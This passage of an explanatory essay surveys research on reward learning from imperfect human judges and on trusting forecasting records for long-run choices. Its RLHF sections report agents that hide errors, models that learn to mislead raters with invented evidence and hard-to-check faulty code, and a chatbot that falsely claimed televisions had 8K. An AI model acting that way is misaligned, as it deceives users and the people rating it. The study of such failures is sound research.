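Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these faults occurs whenever the policy that looks best to the judge isn't truly best and the truly best policy doesn't look best. For any policy, the average value to the judge minus the true average return equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best increases this difference, because the value to the judge rises and the true return falls. Average overestimation must therefore rise or average underestimation must fall.

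The faults would disappear if the judge knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly. A judge who knew that the agent always tries to install CUDA and hides its errors would read a silent log as a failure and value that policy at 3, its true average return. But the policy changes during training, so the judge would have to know every version of it.

### What feedback can settle

If the learner knows the judge's belief matrix and accounts for it, the comparisons determine the value of every report, up to a shared constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. The learner still has to infer the returns of histories from the values of reports.

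Lang and colleagues call what remains unsettled the *ambiguity*. It contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the judge's beliefs for every report. A return is a sum of rewards for individual states, so the change must also be one that different state rewards could produce. The ambiguity is a subspace, so it contains every multiple of any change in it. If it contains anything besides zero, it contains changes of any size.

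In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the judge thinks both cases are equally likely, we can add 100 to the return of one and subtract 100 from the other without changing the log's value of 11 or any of the judge's comparisons. A learner that adds the 100 to success with errors suppressed will always suppress them, while one that adds it to success with errors logged will choose the right policy, but only by luck.

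In the NumPy example, the ambiguity contains only zero. The learner compares an immediate failure with an immediate stop and finds that a failure lowers the value by 1. It adds this 1 to the value of "Python installed, NumPy failed" to get the value of Python alone. The judge with 90 per cent trust values the silent log at 4.5 more than Python alone, so NumPy must be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5.

A larger ambiguity is harmless if the same policy is best under all the returns that fit the feedback, just as the funder could choose between its programmes without knowing q exactly. If the best policy depends on which of these returns is correct, the learner needs further assumptions, and choosing the wrong return can lead to a very poor policy. Lang and colleagues give a case in which some of the returns that fit the feedback lead to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF.

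They also tested the idea in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy. A learner with the correct belief matrix found the best policy in three of them. Ambiguity remained in the fourth case and in one of the three successes, and they attributed that success to luck.

### When the learner misjudges the judge

If there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed belief matrix causes at most a proportional error in the inferred returns, though the constant of proportionality can be large. For example, if the judge trusts silent logs 90 per cent of the time and the learner assumes 80, the learner infers that NumPy is worth 4.5/0.8 = 5.6 instead of 5 and still makes the right choice. But if the judge trusts them 10 per cent of the time and the learner assumes 20, it infers a value of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 instead of 5. The default log then seems to earn only 0.75 on average, so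 the learner chooses the verbose log again.

Even a roughly correct belief matrix is hard to obtain. Beliefs differ from person to person, and Lang and colleagues point out that in complex environments people don't form beliefs about the whole state of the world. They suggest modelling what judges expect about a few features that matter to them. They also mention combining easily collected judgements based on reports with harder-to-collect ones based on full observation, which would serve the same purpose as a funder's audits.

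The learner can't infer the judge's beliefs just from the same comparisons. A judge who values the silent log at 4.5 more than Python alone might value NumPy at 5 and have 90 per cent trust, or value it at 10 and have 45 per cent trust.

### Separating goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They assume that an observer sees only the behaviour but already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation cannot help.

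Any reward function fits any behaviour, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and produces that behaviour anyway. Suppose a man skips his medical check-up every year. All of these explanations fit:

1. He wants to stay healthy but puts things off.
2. He wants nothing in particular and skips the check-up regardless.
3. He values whatever he does for its own sake, and he always does what he values most.
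4. He wants to be ill, and his planner treats every want as its opposite, so he acts just like the man in the first explanation.

We might expect a preference for simple explanations to rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits must be enough to generate the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest one for the behaviour itself. The second and third explanations add only a few lines to that program, which makes them about as simple as an explanation can be. The first also has to specify how much the man puts things off and in which situations. The fourth only reverses two signs in the first, so the two are about equally complex. (The funder with three indicators had a similar problem, because reversing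 all of them left their agreement unchanged.)

The argument has limits, some of which they acknowledge. Program length depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the sensible explanation could be the shortest. The theorem therefore covers only languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex, and support this with evidence about human biases, but do not prove it.

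Asking the man what he values doesn't remove the problem, because his answer is also behaviour that the observer has to explain. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with the order of the questions.

The most practical reply is to add assumptions about the planner. Some researchers have inferred preferences together with specific biases, such as a particular way of discounting the future. Others start with a nearly rational planner and adjust it to fit a person's systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this work as promising. They note that people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. Lang and colleagues make such an assumption when they attribute all of a judge's errors to noise and incomplete information.

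### Does training on ratings raise approval without correctness?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with human judges. They trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one that imitated people's judgements of answers to such questions and one that had learned from general chatbot preferences. For the programs, the reward was 1 if a program passed its two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests.

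For each task, judges assessed answers to 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged the passage questions had three minutes for each answer, and the 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes. Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved in any of them. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

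| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test a judge wrote. Judges spent slightly longer on the programs from after training (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't making less effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model's answers became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

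Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage, although the human judges could consult it. The learner saw only the beginning, because the code cut passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. According to a check with the language model GPT-4o, 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question, so in those cases the learner had little to gain except by sounding convincing.

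They reran the passage task with the general reward model, giving both the learner and the reward model the full text. They also used a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they used the newer model but left out the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. The full text therefore explains most of the improvement, but the experiment doesn't show how much came from giving it to the reward model and how much from giving it to the learner.

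*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the re-examination, includes a reply from the original team. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text, and that many developers also have to shorten their inputs. This is a reasonable way to model a poorly informed judge, but it doesn't explain why the learner should lack the passage too.

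The re-examination covers one of the three cases and includes no human judges. Chandna and colleagues also found shortened inputs in about a third of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there. They don't dispute that training on approval can reward a learner for misleading people. But their results show that the 2024 figures for passages are a poor guide to what happens when both the learner and the judge have the relevant text.

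*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports that models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions, had fallen by an average of 25 per cent by the end of preference training. Most of the fall came from an earlier stage, in which the models learned to imitate example answers, so it is weak evidence about the effect of ratings.

### Judges who see what happened next

A judge can also be poorly informed because the consequences come after the judgment. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers who wanted a product with a particular feature. Only the chatbot could see the features of the three products. A shopper who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose product lacked the feature scored −1. Anyone else scored the price of the cheapest product with the feature divided by the price they paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8.

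A larger language model played the shopper and compared 10,000 pairs of conversations for training. When this judge rated the advice immediately, satisfaction rose during training but the shopper's true score fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When the judge first saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase, satisfaction and the true score both rose, and the chatbot admitted that none of the televisions had 8K. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern with restaurant and course recommendations. They also report that human participants did better, and were more satisfied, with the chatbot trained on simulated outcomes.

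They argue that the simulation helps even if it is inaccurate, as long as it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper. The chatbot then can't improve its rating by making the shopper too optimistic, but any errors in the simulation remain. If the simulation wrongly predicts that a cheap television will last ten years, the chatbot will learn to recommend that television. In a shop, someone can eventually check the prediction against real purchases, but nobody can do this when the outcome is never observed.

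## Using a track record to decide about unseen long-run results

Suppose the funder cares about how people will live two hundred years from now. Audits would come too late, and nobody has records linking today's indicators to outcomes two centuries later. But some of the funder's ways of making decisions have a good track record on results it could see, so it could keep using those.

### Why good results are not enough

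Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, argue that good performance offers little guidance about which methods to trust for such aims. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Convergence theorems, including those for bandits and logical induction, promise good performance on outcomes that the learner observes.
2. People with long-run aims see only proxies. Nobody has a set of past cases showing, for example, which interventions on advanced AI systems led to catastrophe.
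3. To get from the proxies to the aim, they have to assume that whatever made a method succeed before is also at work in the new case. Gut feeling may be a good guide to a stranger's character and a bad guide to share prices, and psychology gives some idea why.
4. Past success can't justify that assumption by itself. Someone who says "my assumptions of this kind have been right before" is relying on another assumption of the same kind, and so on without end.
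5. The reasoning therefore has to rest on principles that people accept for other reasons, such as giving more weight to simpler hypotheses or equal weight to symmetrical possibilities.

Clifton and DiGiovanni add that the theorems assume a learner can always try again, whereas some choices about the long run are traps.

Step 4 also affects people who avoid theories about mechanisms and simply ask how often similar forecasts came true. Suppose an adviser predicts that a new school law will leave people better off in two hundred years. The adviser has answered 400 questions that have since resolved, and got 300 right:

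| Which past questions count as similar? | Number | Right |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 400 | 75% |
| Questions about elections | 300 | 80% |
| Questions about social policy | 100 | 60% |
| Social policy, more than five years ahead | 20 | 50% |

The funder could test which grouping best predicted the adviser's success on later questions. If grouping by topic did best, the funder would have a reason to use 60 per cent for the next policy question that will resolve. But the test would include only resolved questions, so applying its result to the school law assumes that the law resembles them in the ways that matter, and any test of that assumption would also have to use resolved questions.

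### The case for trusting the record

The researcher Gregory Lewis, whom Clifton and DiGiovanni quote, takes the opposite view. Political forecasters combine weak evidence about many factors that affect each other, and they may miss something important. Yet even quick forecasts tend to beat chance. Lewis argues that this record justifies trusting similar guesses about long-run effects, at least as "better than nothing". He sees the difference between the two tasks as one of degree, and argues that if people's guesses lean toward the truth at all, they will do better by using them than by withholding judgment.

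His own record illustrates the claim. In late 2017 he put a 10 per cent chance on another EU country scheduling a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. None did, so his Brier score for that forecast was 0.02. On the scale he used, 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible score, and always answering 50 per cent earns 0.5. He averaged about 0.23 over all his forecasts, and the median forecaster about 0.32 on the same questions. (One reader objected that 0.32 is worse than the 0.25 anyone would get by always saying 50 per cent. That figure belongs to a version of the score that is half as large.)

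Still, 0.5 is easy to beat. If a fifth of the events in a set of yes-or-no questions happen, a person who answers 20 per cent every time scores 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. So some of the success in such records may come from knowing how often such events happen. Lewis replies that forecasters often have to go well beyond these base rates, for instance when rumours about an official's job reach the press. That is fair, but forecasters usually have a base rate to start from, and nobody has one for whether school laws turn out well after two centuries.

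A broader defence of using a track record is that all induction goes from observed cases to unobserved ones. Next year's election will be unlike any before it, and no one can justify a forecast of it without relying on induction somewhere. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, a 2026 essay, compares worries about unknowable long-run effects to radical scepticism. If people could believe only what they can prove to a sceptic, they would believe almost nothing.

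On this reply, the regress applies to next year's election as much as to the school law, so it can't by itself show that the long-run forecast is worse. To distinguish the two forecasts, Clifton and DiGiovanni need their claim about mechanisms. People know a good deal about how elections work, and much less about what connects a law to life two hundred years later.

### Copying the methods with the best record

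The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has tried to justify induction without assuming it, and his argument depends on a regret theorem. In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019) he defends *meta-induction*, the practice of following whichever methods have predicted best so far. The methods can be anything, including trend lines, expert opinion and crystal balls. One version works like this:

1. Every method forecasts the next event with a number between 0 and 1.
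2. The meta-inductivist takes each method's average score so far and subtracts its own. It ignores methods that have done no better than itself, and averages the other forecasts with weights proportional to their lead.
3. The event occurs, and everyone receives a score of 1 minus the error.

Suppose that after 100 rounds a trend line has an average score of 0.80, a panel of experts 0.77, a crystal ball 0.60 and the meta-inductivist 0.75. The trend line leads the meta-inductivist by 0.05 and the panel leads it by 0.02, so their weights are 5/7 and 2/7. If the trend line's next prediction is 0.9 and the panel's is 0.2, the meta-inductivist predicts 0.7.

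With m methods and n rounds, the best method's average score exceeds the meta-inductivist's by at most √(m/n). For three methods, that limit is 0.17 after 100 rounds and 0.017 after 10,000. Like the exponential-weights bound, this one holds for every sequence of events, even one in which the future is nothing like the past. The meta-inductivist doesn't need to choose at random, though, because it can average the forecasts, and the error of an average forecast is never larger than the average of the errors.

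Schurz's defence of induction starts from the theorem that meta-induction does about as well in the long run as the best method available to it, which holds without any assumption about nature. He then argues that inductive methods such as science have had the best scores so far, so a meta-inductivist should follow them now. In a 2020 paper, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg judged that this comes remarkably close to a justification of induction, but that it can justify only sticking with induction for now, not committing to it permanently.

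The argument needs step 3 because the scores come from events that the meta-inductivist has seen. If it never sees any, every lead stays at zero and the theorem doesn't favour any method. It could instead learn its weights on visible events and use them for hidden ones. Suppose the trend line and the panel both give a probability of 0.9 to each of a series of distant events that never happen, while the crystal ball gives 0.2. If the meta-inductivist ignores the crystal ball, it would predict 0.9 and score 0.1 each time, while the crystal ball would score 0.8. Its visible record would stay as good as before, so the weights would never change. The argument also supports using a method only "for now", which is weak support for an irreversible choice, since the funder can't switch methods after acting.

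A defender of meta-induction could try to learn whether success on short-run questions transfers to longer-run ones. People can observe whether the methods that did best on one-year questions also did best on ten-year questions, so a meta-inductivist can score competing rules for predicting this. The theorem then covers transfers that people live to see. Going from ten years to two hundred is a further step, and nobody has scored rules for predicting whether success transfers that far.

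### How accuracy changes with distance

Some people are consistently better than others at short-range forecasting. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. It recruited thousands of volunteers online and each year put the best 2 per cent, called superforecasters, into teams. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives a correlation of about 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next, which is too high for luck to explain. Most of the questions were about events less than a year away. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

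Forecasts are less accurate at longer range. Before that project, Tetlock had collected predictions from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades, and their accuracy fell toward chance as the predictions reached about five years ahead.

A 2023 study by Tetlock and co-authors was designed to give long-range forecasters a better chance by using questions about things that change slowly. In 1988 and 1997, experts had estimated the probability that countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that national borders would shift, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat non-specialists on their subject, but specialists in borders had no such advantage on theirs. Accuracy also fell faster over longer time spans on topics where specialists had no advantage at short range. So some expertise can last for decades, and short-range results gave a clue about which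 topics it would last on.

Because such changes are rare, a single event can alter the conclusion. Tetlock and his co-authors rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. If Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, the experts' advantage would have been larger, while a nuclear war before 2022 would have eliminated it.

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about both near-term events and the risk of human extinction. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent, and the median expert put it at 6 per cent. By mid-2025 a few dozen of the near-term questions had resolved. The institute found that the two groups had been about equally accurate on them overall, though both had underestimated progress in AI. It found no clear relation between a person's accuracy and their estimate of extinction risk. These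 records would therefore give a funder little help in deciding which estimate for 2100 to believe.

None of these studies reaches beyond 25 years. They also test forecasts of what will happen, whereas the funder needs to know what difference its action will make. An expert may be right that a border has a 95 per cent chance of lasting 25 years without knowing whether a particular treaty makes that more or less likely. Randomised trials measure what difference an action makes, but the longest that Bernard and colleagues examined ran for 20 years.

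The funder could fit a curve to the decline and extend it. Suppose forecasters beat chance by 30 percentage points at one year and by 6 points at 25 years. If their advantage is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of years ahead, about 2 points remain at 200 years. If it shrinks by a constant percentage each year, about one twenty-thousandth of a point remains. Results at five and ten years could show which curve fits better over the first 25 years. But the funder would still have to assume that the curve continues after that, and that the advantage can't turn negative.

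### From a weak signal to no answer

Since 2025 DiGiovanni has developed a more ambitious argument. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets it out in three premises. They concern a person who wants to choose between actions by their effects on everyone, everywhere, for all time:

- To prefer A to B on these grounds, the person must in some sense expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would assign A the higher expected value.
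- If the person's picture of the consequences is too coarse, they have no basis for expecting this of A or of B. The two actions are then incomparable.
- Everyone's picture is in fact that coarse, for every pair of actions, partly because there are possibilities nobody has thought of.

If all three hold, concern for total consequences gives no reason to prefer any action over another. Honesty or compassion can still guide a choice, so DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters. Incomparability differs from a tie because slightly improving one of two tied options makes it the better one, while two incomparable options may remain incomparable after such an improvement.

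Arguing against Lewis, DiGiovanni accepts that near-term forecasting provides some weak evidence in favour of long-run intuitions, but he raises considerations on the other side. People may tend to think of the possibilities they find interesting, which need not be a fair sample, and detailed models of the long run give unclear results. He finds no principled way to weigh these considerations against the forecasting record. A hunch about how to weigh them would raise the same question of whether to trust it.

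The disagreement affects Lewis's condition that guesses are right more often than wrong. Suppose a right guess about which action is better gains 1 and a wrong guess loses 1. If guesses are right 51 per cent of the time, following them gains 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 on average. If the funder can only say that its guesses are right between 45 and 60 per cent of the time, the average gain is somewhere between −0.10 and 0.20. Following guesses that are right 51 per cent of the time can still lose on average if a wrong guess loses more than a right one gains. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, the average is 0.51 − 0.98 = −0.47.

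Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects that ordinary decisions also involve crude models and things nobody thought of, yet people aren't clueless about those decisions. DiGiovanni agrees that the difference is one of degree. He puts the threshold for cluelessness at the point where the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the model's missing details. This test is usable for a model with a few numbers in it, but people can disagree about which choices are arbitrary, and therefore about whether the threshold has been reached.

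Other critics, including Lewis, say that people who commit to precise probabilities make better decisions. DiGiovanni replies that "better" needs a standard. If it means better on average over past problems, the critic has assumed that the present problem is like a random draw from those. *The Learning Trap*, an essay from July 2026, tries to move past competing intuitions by simulating a precise Bayesian alongside agents that treat options as incomparable. A simulation can show which agent does better under given rules, but its programmer has to decide how the agents' observations relate to the outcomes that count. The two sides disagree about that relation for the far future.

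### Does a history of surprises count against forecasters?

DiGiovanni also makes his own inductive argument. People who tried to improve the world at large have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions, so more reversals are likely. One of his clearest examples is the campaign to get people to eat less beef. Some people switch to chicken or fish, and because these animals are much smaller, far more of them suffer for the same amount of meat.

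In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session with DiGiovanni in July 2026, one participant doubted that such cases show much. He recalled reading about the problem of smaller animals in a 2007 post, so he thought campaigners who overlooked it had misjudged a known risk. He also thought that debates among effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible, had mostly become more precise since about 2016, while the list of considerations had changed little. DiGiovanni answered that knowing vaguely that a plan might backfire is different from knowing how, and that people gave the risks too little weight because they lacked the details.

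Another participant thought the movement was too young to provide a test and suggested looking back a thousand years, to when Chinese alchemists discovered gunpowder while seeking eternal life. They could hardly have foreseen modern warfare. The first participant thought such examples were less convincing than they appear, partly because research on historical persistence generally finds weaker effects than people might imagine.

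This argument from surprises also appeals to a track record, so it too needs a reference class. Diet campaigns may suggest frequent reversals, while vaccination campaigns would suggest few. But DiGiovanni needs less from the record than Lewis, who needs it to show that long-run guesses point the right way more often than not. DiGiovanni only needs it to make the range of plausible values wide enough to include both gains and losses.

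He doesn't require anyone to observe the distant outcome. In *AMA* he says that enough information about the world, with good enough modelling, could in principle settle some comparisons. But he doubts that accuracy on near-term proxies carries over to distant outcomes precisely enough to settle them, even if AI made forecasts a few years ahead much more accurate.

### What could justify the step

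Clifton and DiGiovanni are right that the convergence theorems alone don't justify trusting a good record on unseen results. This doesn't show that the extrapolation is wrong, or that the funder should suspend judgment. They favour suspending judgment where other principles don't settle a question, but accept that someone who finds different principles compelling could adopt a precise prior based on simplicity and maximise expected value.

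A known mechanism can support predictions about the distant future. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,100 years, so roughly 75 per cent of a buried sample will remain after 10,000 years. No one has watched a sample for that long, but physicists understand the decay and have measured its rate. Whether the buried plutonium will harm anyone by then also depends on who lives nearby and what they know about the site. A funder that relies on mechanisms has to trace each link between its programme and the distant result and give a reason to think that each will hold for long enough, which will usually be hardest for the social links.

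Simplicity is harder to use because competing hypotheses can both be simple. "This method works" is simpler than "this method works for 25 years and then stops", but the evidence on distance already suggests that accuracy falls, and "accuracy falls to nothing" is also a simple hypothesis. Someone who relies on simplicity has to say which hypotheses they are comparing and how they measure complexity. They also need a reason to trust simple hypotheses here other than that simple hypotheses have worked before, since that reason would restart the regress.

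The funder can also settle the question with a symmetric prior. One questioner in *AMA* raised an example from the philosopher James Joyce, in which someone draws a coin from an urn where every coin that favours one side is matched by another that favours the opposite side equally strongly. The drawn coin could have any bias, but the sensible probability of either side is one half, and DiGiovanni agrees. If a programme's unseen effects are symmetric in the same way, they cancel in expectation and the funder can decide by the visible ones.

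The problem with the symmetry argument is that the possible good and bad unseen effects have to balance almost exactly. Suppose a programme has a visible gain of 1 and an unseen effect of either +1,000 or −1,000. At even odds the expected total is 1, but if the bad effect has a probability of 50.1 per cent, the expected total is 1 − 2 = −1. DiGiovanni argues that not knowing which way the unseen effects lean is no reason to treat them as exactly balanced. Someone who defends the symmetry has to explain what corresponds to the matching coins in the urn.

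The sceptical case also needs support. To show that two programmes are incomparable, DiGiovanni has to show that the range of reasonable estimates of the difference between them includes both positive and negative values. Saying that something might have been overlooked isn't enough, since that is true of every decision. He claims that this condition holds for every pair of actions, so a single counterexample would refute him. The narrower claim about convergence theorems is harder to refute, because it would stand even if some long-run comparisons turned out to be easy.

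Some of this disagreement can be tested. DiGiovanni suggests comparing forecasting methods in fields where people have discovered decisive new considerations at different rates. Whether a method stayed accurate as such discoveries became more common, or became much less accurate, would be evidence about whether to trust it in unfamiliar situations. However, the study would still only cover fields where the results were eventually observed.
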